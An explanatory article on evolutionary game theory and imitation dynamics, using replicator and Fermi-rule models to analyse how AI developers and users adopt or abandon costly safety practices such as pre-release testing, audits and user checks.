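# Imitation dynamics as a model of how AI developers and users adopt or abandon safety practices

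## Copying what seems to work: the basic idea

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members interact repeatedly and change their behaviour over time. Biologists developed it to explain how animals fight, and economists later adapted it to people and firms. In one family of its models, called imitation dynamics, members of a population switch behaviour by copying others, and the chance that they copy depends on how much each behaviour benefits those who adopt it. Researchers have since used such models to study why companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the people who use them, adopt or abandon costly precautions.

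Suppose a company has just finished training a new model. It could spend six weeks testing whether the model helps with cyberattacks or misbehaves when it works unsupervised, or it could release the model now. Nobody at the company can confidently predict how much the delay would hurt the business or what the tests would catch, so they look at what their rivals did. One rival tested for two months last year and lost customers to a quicker competitor. Another skipped most of its tests, launched in the spring and has had no visible trouble since, so the company decides to skip its tests too.

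In the theory, testing and skipping are strategies, meaning ways a member of the population can behave. A strategy's payoff combines everything the company cares about on one scale, such as revenue and reputation minus the cost of the tests and any accident. The adoption share, x, is the fraction of the population that follows the safety practice at a given time, so if 12 of 40 developers test, x is 0.3. The payoff advantage of safety, Δ, is the payoff of following the practice minus the payoff of not following it. The company in the example judged from a sample of two that Δ was negative.

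Here, a safety practice is a measure that lowers the chance of harm from an AI system but takes money, time or other resources. The definition includes these resources because the spread of a precaution that required none would be much less puzzling.

### How copying works

Copying is attractive because finding out for oneself takes more effort and carries more risk. In *Social Learning Strategies*, a survey of learning across animal species, Kendal notes that researchers often describe learning from others as relatively easy and free of risk. A developer that wants to know whether skipping tests leads to disaster would much rather learn from a rival that skipped them than take the risk itself.

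In the standard copying rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), each player picks another member of the population at random and compares their payoffs from the last round. The player switches to the other's strategy only if the other earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. In a very large population, this rule produces the replicator equation, the best-known formula in the field. Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007) adds that each member reconsiders their strategy only at random moments, as if prompted by an alarm clock.

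A company can follow this rule without knowing the adoption share x or understanding the game. The share still affects its choice, because if most rivals test, a rival picked at random will probably be a tester. *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (2020) says that imitation differs from other learning rules in that imitators need only limited, local information.

Knowing so little has drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a strategy may be doing well only because of the current mix of strategies in the population, and the gain can vanish once many have switched. Skipping tests might be very profitable while most other developers still test and customers therefore trust AI products in general. Imitation also cannot introduce a strategy that nobody is using, a property that *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of such models, calls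 "non-innovative". If no developer runs a certain test, the first to adopt it must do so by some means other than imitation.

### From fighting snakes to firms

The approach began with *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973), which asked why members of the same species seldom fight to kill. Male snakes of many species, for instance, wrestle without using their fangs. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain this restraint by its benefit to the individual, rather than by its benefit to the species, which was the accepted answer. They programmed five fighting strategies and simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing. "Hawk", which always fights dangerously, averaged 80 points against "Mouse", which never does, but lost an average of 19.5 points against another Hawk. A Mouse gained an average of 19.5 points against a Hawk, so Mice spread in a population made up almost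 entirely of Hawks. A strategy's payoff therefore depends on what everyone else is doing, and the approach has kept this idea as it has been applied to other subjects.

In the 1973 paper, the payoffs stood for reproductive success and the strategies were inherited. Economists took up the theory later, and *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) dates a surge of their work to the 1990s. According to Sandholm, they at first kept close to the biologists' interpretation, in which genes fix behaviour. They then saw that models of essentially the same form could describe people making decisions, and that the replicator equation in particular fits the imitation of successful opponents as well as it fits natural selection. Björnerstedt and Weibull worked on this interpretation in *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* (1996). "Evolution" in this sense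 means a change in people's beliefs and habits.

### Copying, own experience and foresight

The company in the example could have reached its decision differently. It might have learned from its own results rather than its rivals', and kept skipping tests because it had skipped them on its last two releases without an accident. Or it might have calculated ahead, estimating the revenue at stake, the chance of a serious failure and the likely reaction of competitors, and then picked the option with the best expected outcome.

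Macy, Benard and Flache, in *Learning*, mainly distinguish backward-looking from forward-looking models. Someone who learns from experience, whether their own or another's, repeats what has worked, while a rational calculator works out consequences in advance, which takes far more thought. Sandholm distinguishes rules under which people find a strategy through somebody already using it from rules under which they evaluate the payoff of every strategy directly. Imitation dynamics cover only copying, which is backward-looking under the first distinction and, under the second, depends on somebody already using the strategy.

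A company's reason for skipping safety tests affects what it does next. A company that copies others will start testing when a rival that tests begins to prosper, while one that learns only from its own record won't notice the rival's success. A company that calculates the likely payoffs can adopt a test that no one has ever run. The choice of rule also changes the models' results. *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games* (2017) compares imitators with players who consider what they would have earned by switching strategies while everyone else kept theirs, and notes that this second rule leads to very different outcomes.

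The spread or collapse of a safety practice is evidence for imitation only to the extent that developers or users adopted or dropped it because they saw others do better. Real organisations surely combine imitation with other mechanisms (a careful calculation may use a rival's results as its main input), so some cases will not fit a single category.

### Why a bad practice can win

Whether copying successful strategies improves outcomes depends on the game. The table below uses the payoffs from Sandholm's example of the prisoner's dilemma, with its two strategies relabeled as testing and skipping. Each cell lists the company's payoff first and the rival's second.

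| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Company skips | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival tests, the company earns 3 by skipping and 2 by testing. If the rival skips, the company earns 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Skipping is better either way, and the rival faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 1 each when they could have earned 2 each by testing. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains from a choice that leaves all of them worse off when all make it.

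Now let a large population play this game, with companies meeting at random. When a share x of them test, a tester earns 2x on average and a skipper earns 3x + (1 − x), which is 1 + 2x. The payoff advantage of safety is therefore

Δ = 2x − (1 + 2x) = −1

at every adoption share. Anyone who compares a typical tester with a typical skipper will see the skipper ahead by one point, and testing dies out. Meanwhile the average payoff across the population is 1 + x, which falls from 2 to 1 as the testers disappear. At x = 0.9 a tester earns 1.8. By the time x has dropped to 0.1 the skippers, who are still winning every comparison, earn only 1.2. Each switch looked sensible to the company that made it.

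Calculating the payoffs does not stop a player from skipping in a single round of this game, because the table shows that skipping has the higher payoff. Someone who foresees the whole slide might instead try to change the game by asking for a law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a proposal from Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, whose principles for AI legislation include testing and auditing. That looks more like foresight than copying, although we can't be sure of his motives from a published proposal.

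The table may not fit AI well, because it assumes that a company which skips tests escapes most of the resulting harm. If each company that skips tests instead bears an expected loss of h from accidents, both of its payoffs from skipping fall by h, and Δ becomes h − 1. When h is larger than 1, testing has the higher payoff and copying spreads it. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, argue that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its own developers and immediate users, which would raise h. But they also describe AI development as often winner-takes-most, and a large prize for speed favours skipping tests. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, summarises a fuller model of this conflict, a race game in which companies that skip tests develop faster but risk disaster.

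### Developers, deployers and users

Two populations make choices of this sort. The first is developers, who train AI models, and deployers, who build those models into products and services. They choose how to build and release their systems. The second is users, who choose whether to adopt a system and how closely to check what it does.

For developers, the most basic safety practice is testing before release. Others are monitoring models that staff already use inside the company and giving outside auditors access. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version internally for anything but safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.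 This would burden the company's own engineers, who would have to do without their best tool during the wait. A legislature would set the wait, so developers would comply because the law required it, and imitation would play little part. A deployer's practices are more modest, such as requiring a person to approve payments or limiting which files and accounts an AI agent can reach. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as editing code or sending messages.

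Users can also adopt safety practices when they work with an agent, such as reading each command before approving it, comparing a figure in a generated report with its source, or keeping passwords out of the agent's reach. Each check takes only a few seconds or minutes of attention, but the checks recur all day and most find nothing. The social dilemma describes users less well, because the user who skips a check is often the one who suffers for it. It fits better when the unchecked work goes on to someone else.

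The two populations also affect each other. If customers avoid untested products, testing becomes more profitable and Δ rises for developers. Modellers have been slow to include this effect. Han and colleagues criticise existing work for neglecting the social context of AI development, including how much users trust AI systems in areas such as finance and healthcare.

### Two assumptions, and what could test them

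The basic model assumes that the population is well-mixed, so every member is equally likely to meet, observe and copy every other. It also assumes that the benefits and drawbacks of a practice are visible, so members who compare payoffs are comparing the right things. These assumptions simplify the mathematics, but neither is obviously true of AI.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much it can matter who meets whom. Two players each demand a share of a cake, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. In simulations by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, populations settled on equal shares about 62% of the time when any two players were equally likely to meet. Under the same rules, equal shares became virtually certain when players had a modest tendency (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1) to meet others of their own type. There is little reason to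 expect encounters between AI developers to be random, because developers are few, differ enormously in size and watch some rivals much more closely than others.

Visibility is even less reliable. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say AI companies have many times not deployed safeguards on models they use internally. Rivals can see when a company launches a product, but it is much harder for them to see whether its safeguards were switched on. Nobody can observe an accident that a safeguard prevented.

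Mathematical models, experiments and records of actual conduct bear on these assumptions in different ways. A model can show what follows if people copy by a given rule in a given game, but not whether people actually copy that way. Experiments provide better evidence of that because the experimenter controls what participants know about each other's payoffs and can observe what makes them switch. However, the stakes are small and the sessions short, and Han and colleagues list the link between short experiments and long-run dynamics among the field's open problems.

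Published safety policies, incident reports and logs of what users approved record decisions with real stakes, but they rarely show why those decisions were made. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. Their testimony suggests that Δ is negative, or at least that they believe it is. It doesn't show whether a company copied its rivals, learned from its own launches or calculated the payoffs, because insiders could say the same thing in each case.

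## How copying rules lead to the replicator equation

A copying rule describes what one member of a population does after looking at another, and the replicator equation describes how the whole population changes as a result. When the only two strategies are following a safety practice and not following it, deriving the equation from the rule takes a few lines of algebra.

### Copying in proportion to the payoff difference

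Take a large, well-mixed population in which a share x follows the practice and members use the standard copying rule. At each step one random member looks at a random peer and, if the peer earned more, copies it with a probability equal to the difference between their payoffs. (For this to be a valid probability, the payoff scale must be such that no two payoffs differ by more than 1.)

The adoption share can change only when the two members use different strategies. The member reconsidering is a non-follower with probability 1 − x, and the peer is a follower with probability x, so a non-follower looks at a follower with probability x(1 − x). A follower looks at a non-follower equally often. Assume for now that all followers earn the same, all non-followers earn the same, and followers earn more by Δ. A non-follower who sees a follower then switches with probability Δ, while a follower who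 sees a non-follower stays put. If Δ is negative, only followers switch, with probability −Δ. In both cases the expected net gain in followers per revision is x(1 − x)Δ. If each member reconsiders once per unit of time on average, the adoption share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ(x)

which is the replicator equation for two strategies. Writing Δ(x) allows the payoff advantage to change as the practice spreads.

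When x = 0.4 and Δ = 0.2, the net flow is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048 per revision. In a population of 1,000 whose members each reconsider about once a quarter, the number of followers would be growing at a rate of 48 a quarter.

*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) lists two rules besides the proportional one that lead to the same equation. Under "imitation of success", members ignore their own payoff and copy a random peer with a probability that rises with the peer's payoff. Under "imitation driven by dissatisfaction", they ignore the peer's payoff and are more likely to switch when their own payoff is lower. Under both rules, members switch in both directions, but the net flow is again proportional to x(1 − x)Δ. The replicator equation can therefore describe developers that copy a random firm after a bad year as well as those that compare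 results carefully.

The replicator equation can arise without copying. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) notes that the equation also describes a single individual who plays often and adjusts the probability of each choice in small steps. An adoption curve that fits the equation is therefore weak evidence of imitation.

### Why change is slow at both ends

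In the product x(1 − x), x is the share of the population that follows the practice and can be copied, and 1 − x is the share that could still adopt it. The product is 0.25 when half the population follows the practice but only about 0.01 when 1% or 99% does.

If Δ stays fixed, the odds x/(1 − x) grow exponentially at rate Δ. At Δ = 0.2, a practice takes about 23 units of time to go from 1% to 50% and about another 23 to reach 99%. Going from 40% to 60% takes about 4.

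Decline follows the same curve in reverse. At Δ = −0.2, a practice that 99% of the population follows takes about 12 units of time to fall to 90%, then only about 22 more to fall to 10%. High adoption is therefore poor evidence that a practice is secure, because the early part of a collapse is easy to mistake for stability.

### The Fermi rule and the intensity of selection

Under the proportional rule nobody ever copies a peer who earned less. Real copiers presumably make that mistake sometimes, and many modellers allow for it with the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, use it to cover everything from random drift to strict imitation of the better-paid. A member copies its peer with probability

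1 / (1 + e^(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff)))

β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, the member copies the peer with probability 1/2, whatever the payoffs. As β grows, the chance of copying a peer with a higher payoff approaches 1, and the chance of copying a peer with a lower payoff approaches 0.

The derivation runs as before, except that switches now go both ways. Non-followers become followers at the rate x(1 − x)/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), and followers become non-followers at the rate x(1 − x)/(1 + e^(βΔ)). Subtracting the second rate from the first gives

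dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The table gives the flows per revision at x = 0.4 and Δ = 0.2, rounded to three decimals.

| Rule | Switches to the practice | Switches away from it | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Fermi, β = 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.024 |
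| Fermi, β = 10 | 0.211 | 0.029 | 0.183 |
| Always copy a better-paid peer | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |

Under the Fermi rule, the two kinds of switch always add up to 0.24 per revision in this example, so β affects which way members switch but not how many do. The total number of policy changes therefore doesn't show how much payoffs matter.

When βΔ is small, tanh(βΔ/2) is close to βΔ/2, and the Fermi equation becomes the replicator equation running at β/2 times the speed, so the flow at β = 1 is half the flow under the proportional rule. When βΔ is large, the rule saturates. At β = 10, for example, doubling Δ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the net flow by only about a quarter. Since β and Δ appear only as a product, modellers who call a particular β strong or weak also need to state the payoff scale.

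The Fermi rule departs from the replicator equation because the probability of copying is a curved function of the payoff difference. *Discrete Stochastic Processes, Replicator and Fokker-Planck Equations of Coevolutionary Dynamics* (Claussen, 2008) compares the Fermi rule with a linear one, under which members copy a peer with an equal payoff half the time and one with a lower payoff somewhat less often. Members therefore make mistakes under the linear rule too, but it still gives the ordinary replicator equation.

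### Where the rules agree

A rest point is an adoption share at which the net flow is zero. Both equations have rest points at x = 0, at x = 1 and wherever Δ(x) = 0. Because tanh(βΔ/2) always has the same sign as Δ, x moves in the same direction under both equations at every share, and only the speed differs. A rest point that is stable under one is therefore stable under the other. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) makes the same point about the replicator equation, in which the intensity of selection changes the speed but not the direction or stability. This helps with questions such as whether a safety practice eventually spreads or dies out, because nobody knows which formula developers follow, or whether they follow one at all.

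The agreement between copying rules is less reliable with three or more strategies, for instance if developers can also run a cheap, superficial test. A population with two strategies can only move along a line, but with three it moves within a triangle, where the relative speeds of the flows between strategies affect its path and can change where it ends up from a given start. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* makes this distinction in its results. When only two of its strategies are present, the direction of change is the same under any rule that gives strategies with higher payoffs higher growth rates. Its long-run results with all the strategies present hold for the replicator equation but may not hold for other rules.

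Mertikopoulos and Viossat change how members choose what to copy. In the standard set-up, a member meets one random peer, and a strictly dominated strategy (one that earns less than some alternative in every situation) always dies out. In their variant, a member meets several peers and considers one of the strategies they use, with each strategy equally likely to be chosen. Someone who meets two followers of one strategy, two of another and one of a third is equally likely to consider any of the three, so members consider a rare strategy more often than they would if they met one random peer. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that a dominated strategy can then survive indefinitely in some games with more than two strategies, even though members only switch to strategies that earn more. This cannot happen with two strategies as long as members compare payoffs.

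A dominated strategy can survive even with only two strategies if members imitate successful peers without considering their own payoff. This can happen if anyone who meets a peer with the same strategy tries once more to find someone with a different one. The dominated strategy then survives if its payoff is more than half that of the better strategy, and at 80% of the better payoff, it keeps a third of the population. A bad or needlessly expensive practice could therefore persist without any hidden benefit.

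The derivation also assumes a single population, but developers and users, or developers and inspectors, are separate populations whose payoffs depend on each other. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) notes that standard derivations are difficult or impossible to extend to two populations of unequal size, and derives its equations from individuals' switching probabilities instead.

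### Why copy in proportion?

*Why Imitate, and if So, How?* (Schlag 1996, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998) gives a reason to copy a peer with a higher payoff only some of the time. In Schlag's model, someone repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs, remembers nothing from earlier rounds, and sees the latest action and payoff of one other person. The chooser wants a rule that never lowers their expected payoff, whatever the odds attached to each action.

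Very few rules pass this test, which imposes two conditions. First, a person may switch only to the action they have just seen, because that action might be as good as their own while every unseen one is the worst possible. Second, when two people with different actions observe each other, the difference between their chances of switching must be proportional to the difference between their payoffs. Among the rules that meet both conditions, Schlag argues for copying peers with higher payoffs, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference and as high as possible without any probability exceeding one. No other rule that passes the test gives a larger expected improvement. Among those that do equally well, this rule involves the least switching and is the only one under which nobody copies a worse result.

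The obvious alternative, always copying someone who did better, fails because a single good result may be luck. Suppose one action always yields 0.2, while another yields 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.4. Someone with the steady action who observes the gamble sees a better result 40% of the time. Someone with the gamble who observes the steady action sees a better result 60% of the time. If everyone copies whatever looks better, the population drifts to the steady action, even though its average payoff is half as large. Under the proportional rule, the chance of switching is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 toward the gamble and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 away from it. The gap, 0.20, equals the difference in average payoffs. When harms are rare, always copying the better result can likewise spread a risky practice with a lower average payoff, because that practice looks better in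 most comparisons.

Schlag's argument assumes that people have no memory, but a company with records of its past launches can do better than someone without any. It also assumes that any two people are equally likely to observe each other, whereas a small AI developer surely watches the market leader more closely than the leader watches it. The maximum rate of copying is one divided by the range of possible payoffs. If payoffs can fall to −100 instead of 0 while the best remains 1, a member who sees another earn 0.2 more should copy them only about 0.2% of the time. Cautious copying in this sense is extremely slow where disasters are possible, and a developer that drops a safeguard after seeing one rival prosper without it is not following Schlag's advice.

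### From single results to the equation

The derivation above assumed that everyone with the same strategy earns the same. But a copier usually sees only one of a peer's results, which depends partly on whom that peer happened to deal with. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) proves that the proportional rule still leads to the replicator equation in this case. An earlier proof assumed that members average their payoffs over many games and sometimes copy peers who did worse, but Fontanari assumes neither.

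In his model, each member plays one game against a random opponent and receives that game's payoff. He lists every way a member can end a step using strategy A: it already used A and was not asked to reconsider, it used A and met another A player, it used A and met a B player but kept A, or it used B and copied an A player with a higher payoff. Adding up these probabilities and letting the population grow without limit gives the rate of change of A's share, x. Lucky results lead some members to copy the worse strategy, but these errors cancel on average because the chance of copying is a linear function of the payoff difference. The rate therefore equals the difference between the two strategies' expected payoffs, multiplied by x(1 − x) and divided by the largest possible payoff difference.

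With a curved rule such as Fermi, the errors do not cancel, and Fontanari points out that the replicator equation no longer follows. In the example of the steady action and the gamble, Fermi copiers who see single results correctly favour the gamble at β = 1, but at β = 10 the steady action spreads instead, even though it is worse. The agreement between the proportional and Fermi rules therefore holds when members compare typical payoffs. When members react strongly to individual successes and failures, as companies seem to do when they follow each other's product launches, the rules can differ in the direction of change as well as its speed.

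### Imitating the best

Another common rule is to look at everybody and copy whoever earned the most. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) applies this "imitate the best" rule to an industry in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Occasionally a firm ignores the rule and tries a random quantity. In the long run, all firms end up at the competitive (or "Walrasian") output, where the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. They get there even though each would earn more if all produced less.

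*Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) used a market experiment that illustrates the mechanism. Three firms produce at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If each produces 30, the price is 30 and each earns 900. If one firm then raises its output to 32, the price drops to 28, and that firm earns 896 while its rivals earn 840 each. It earns less than before but more than its rivals, so they copy it, and each firm then earns 768. Further increases push output up to 40 each, where the price and everyone's profit are zero. A firm that cuts back from there to 38 earns 76 while its rivals earn 80 each, so nobody copies it.

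Imitators copy whoever is ahead, and a firm can get ahead by hurting its rivals more than itself. For example, a developer that skipped safety tests could damage public trust in all AI products, including its own, but gain customers from more careful rivals. Those rivals might then copy it even if it ended up worse off than before, because it would still be ahead of them.

In theory, a small cost difference between firms can undo this result. Apesteguia and colleagues show that a firm with even slightly lower fixed costs can remain the most profitable after a small move away from the competitive output. The others then copy its new output, unaware that its higher profit comes from its lower costs. If firms can adjust output in small enough steps, the industry spends some of its time in the long run at every output level that all the firms could share. In simulations where firms experimented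 at random 10% or 20% of the time, profits were more than 35% higher than without the cost difference. In the laboratory, however, people stayed close to the competitive output with or without the difference. AI developers differ from one another far more than these simulated firms do, so others may credit a developer's success to its light testing when it comes from unusually cheap computing power or a popular existing product.

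Imitating the best can also keep a population from settling down. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, study members with different payoffs who all copy the current highest earner. In populations of 40 to 320 the share using a strategy could go on fluctuating, but the swings shrank as the population grew, and Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that they vanish in the limit of a very large well-mixed population. Endless swings in a safety practice are thus more plausible among a handful of developers than among millions of users. (In small populations chance can also carry a practice to universal adoption or extinction.)

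### Practices that nobody follows

Imitation cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses, so the replicator and Fermi equations both give no change at x = 0, however large Δ is. They also give no change at x = 1, where everyone follows the practice and there is nobody without it to copy. A practice that everyone follows therefore stays in place, however low its payoff.

Modellers therefore add exploration, a small probability μ that a member reconsidering its strategy ignores its peers and picks a strategy at random. With two strategies the proportional rule then gives

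dx/dt = (1 − μ)x(1 − x)Δ + μ(½ − x)

At x = 0 the rate is now μ/2. With μ = 0.01, a population of 1,000 that has never used the practice initially gains 5 followers per unit of time, and copying can then spread the practice if Δ is positive. If Δ is −0.2, the practice settles at about 2.5% of the population instead of disappearing, and others can copy these few followers if conditions later improve. Exploration is also essential in Vega-Redondo's model, because without random experiments any output that all firms shared would last indefinitely.

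Random choice is a crude model of where safety practices come from. Developers adopt new tests because a research team invented them, a customer asked for them or a law required them, and none of these is likely to favour both strategies equally.

### Others' payoffs and one's own

A player who best-responds works out what each strategy would earn, given what the others are doing, and picks the one that would earn the most. An imitator copies a strategy that earned well for others without checking whether it would do as well for itself. In the three-firm market, a firm whose rivals each produce 30 can do no better than produce 30 too. Best-responders would stay at 30 and earn 900 each, while firms that copy the highest earner end up earning nothing.

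Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, find an even starker gap. They study a public goods game, in which each player decides whether to pay into a common pot, which is then multiplied and shared equally among all players. Suppose eight developers can each spend 1 on testing, and each unit spent creates customer trust worth 12 in total, or 1.5 to each developer. Testing leaves a developer 0.5 better off, whatever the others do. But all eight benefit equally from the trust, so developers that skip the tests always earn exactly 1 more than those that run them. Developers that copy higher earners therefore stop testing. Under the Fermi rule, the benefit per unit spent cancels out of every comparison, so raising it further would not encourage testing.

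Foster and colleagues prove that copying rules of this kind cannot keep the average share of contributors above one half when every non-contributor earns more than every contributor and exploration favours neither side. The average share can exceed one half if players instead compare their current payoff with what they themselves would get by switching. Foster and colleagues add that copying works poorly in populations with unequal members, because a strategy that gives one player a high payoff may not do so for another.

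In a large population of identical members who meet at random, the difference in payoff between followers and non-followers equals what a non-follower would gain by switching, so imitators and best-responders move in the same direction whenever both strategies are in use. The two quantities can differ when one member's choice noticeably affects everyone else's payoff, or when a practice is more burdensome for some members than for others. Both conditions hold for the leading AI developers. Users are numerous, so differences in how much effort checking takes and what it protects are likely to matter more than any one user's effect on the rest.

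## When the payoff of safety depends on how many practise it

How Δ changes as a practice spreads determines whether everyone adopts it, only some do, or it disappears. In the next four cases, following a safety practice always subtracts 0.3 from the payoff, and only the benefit it adds differs. The AI examples are illustrations with invented numbers.

### Dying out and levelling off

In the simplest case, the practice returns 0.1 no matter how many others adopt it. Then Δ = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 at every adoption share, and the practice dies out, as testing did in the prisoner's dilemma. Tests for a harm that falls almost entirely on strangers, and that no customer asks about, might have payoffs like these. A grant or fine worth more than 0.2 would make the practice spread, but only while the grant or fine lasted.

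Now let the return fall as more developers follow the practice:

Δ = 0.5 − 0.4x − 0.3

Developers that build on the same open-source software might be in this position. A company that inspects the shared components for tampering protects itself, but once many companies inspect them, somebody else usually finds the problem first and publishes a fix. Δ falls from 0.2 when nobody inspects to −0.2 when everybody does, passing through zero at x = 0.5. Adoption settles at 50% because others copy the inspectors while they earn more, but above that level companies earn more by benefiting from inspections without paying for any. Adoption takes about 30 time units to rise from 5% to 45%, and the same time to fall from 95% to 55%.

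A temporary push achieves little here. If a campaign lifts adoption from 50% to 60%, about half the gain is gone after 7 time units. A lasting change in cost does much more. A cut from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the resting share from 50% to 75%.

### Tipping points

The return can also rise with adoption:

Δ = 0.1 + 0.5x − 0.3

Outside audits might become more valuable to a developer as more developers commission them. When hardly any do, customers don't know what an audit is worth. Once most do, customers expect one and are suspicious of a developer without it. Δ is now negative below x = 0.4 and positive above it, so the practice spreads if its adoption share is above 0.4, the tipping point, and dies out if it is below.

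If one population starts at 35% adoption and another at 45%, Δ is −0.025 in the first and 0.025 in the second, and each initially moves by only about half a percentage point per time unit. The first falls to about 25% after 10 units and 10% after 20, while the second rises to 57% after 10 units and 90% after 21. Someone who saw only the first few units would have trouble telling which population was heading for full adoption.

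In this case a temporary push can have a permanent effect. Once a subsidy has raised the share of the population that practises safety from 0.35 to 0.45, it can end, and copying will keep spreading the practice. A brief scare about costs could likewise destroy a practice that most observers thought was established.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy. Auditing is risk-dominant here because Δ is positive (0.05) at x = 0.5. If audits cost 0.4 instead of 0.3, the tipping point would be 0.6 and not auditing would be risk-dominant, although universal auditing would still be stable once reached.

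### Alarm that builds and fades

In the fourth case the return depends on the recent past. Let A stand for public alarm about AI, which makes customers avoid untested products. Alarm grows when few developers follow the practice, presumably because accidents are then more common, and it fades by itself as people turn to other things:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(A − 0.3)

dA/dt = 0.2(1 − x) − 0.1A

Adoption stops changing when A = 0.3, because alarm then equals the cost of the practice. Alarm stops changing when 0.2(1 − x) = 0.1 × 0.3, which gives x = 0.85. Adoption can therefore stay at 85% with moderate alarm. If everyone adopted the practice, alarm would fade to zero. Adoption would then stay at 100% only because there would be no non-adopter to copy, and the first developer to drop the practice would gain by it.

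Suppose adoption has risen to 90% and alarm is at 0.3. With so few careless developers, alarm fades and developers begin to drop the practice. Adoption falls below 85%, because alarm is now too low to stop it, and reaches a low of about 83% after 21 time units. By then alarm has recovered, and adoption climbs to nearly 86% before falling again. Each full swing takes about 41 time units and is about an eighth as large as the one before. For developers that reconsider their policies once a quarter, 41 units is about ten years.

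The swings shrink because alarm fades in proportion to its level. If alarm instead fell by a constant 0.03 per time unit, the population would have the same resting point, but small swings around it would continue indefinitely at the same size.

### What keeps a cycle going

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) studied a more general version of this loop in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*. In their model, cooperators improve a shared environment and defectors degrade it. Defecting has the higher payoff when the environment is rich, and cooperating does when it is depleted. The population can therefore cycle, with defectors spreading in a rich environment until they deplete it and cooperators then spreading until they restore it.

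Four payoff differences determine whether the cycle continues. Two are gains from matching the other player, either by cooperating with a cooperator in a depleted environment or by defecting against a defector in a rich one. The other two are gains from doing the opposite, either by cooperating with a defector in a depleted environment or by defecting against a cooperator in a rich one. If the product of the first two is larger than the product of the other two, the swings grow. In one example from Weitz and colleagues, the products are 0.375 and 0.125, and the population moves closer and closer to the extremes, staying near each one longer before it switches abruptly. In another, they are 1.5 and 2.85, and the population spirals in to a stable mixture. When the products are equal, the population repeats the same loop indefinitely, and the size of the loop depends on where it started.

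The benefit of doing what others do has to be large enough. Adding this effect to the alarm example makes its swings grow too, but only if Δ also rises by more than about 0.0078 for each percentage point of adoption. The audit example's rise of 0.005 per point would be too small.

Weitz and colleagues prove that the relative speed of the environment and the population does not affect which of these outcomes occurs. That result assumes that only the players' actions change the environment. According to *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026), Tilman and colleagues later extended the model to environments that renew or decay by themselves, as when alarm fades. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) notes that a difference in speed can produce lasting cycles in at least one model of this kind.

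They also found that if cooperating in a depleted environment gives a higher payoff than defecting only when the other player cooperates too, the population moves to general defection and stays there. A stable mixture is possible only if cooperating gives the higher payoff even when the other player defects. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a developer gains by testing after a serious accident while its rivals still don't test. If it would gain only when they tested too, alarm alone cannot restart the practice.

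All of this assumes that members copy each other in proportion to the difference in their payoffs. The Fermi rule leads to the same outcomes when the environment stays fixed and members compare typical payoffs. When the environment also changes, the two rules can lead to different outcomes, as Liu, Cao and Wu (2022) prove in *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics*.

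In one of their examples, the gains from doing what the other player does are 1 and 8, and the gains from doing the opposite are 2 and 3. Under the proportional rule, the product of the first pair (8) exceeds that of the second (6), so the swings grow all the way to the extremes. Near the resting point, payoff differences are small, so the Fermi rule is almost proportional and the swings grow there too. Near the extremes, the Fermi rule saturates, and a gain of 8 has little more effect on copying than a gain of 3. At β = 1, the net copying rates multiply to about 0.46 for the first pair and 0.69 for the second, so the order reverses and the population moves away from the extremes. It therefore settles into a cycle of fixed size, called a limit cycle, which the proportional rule never produces in this model.

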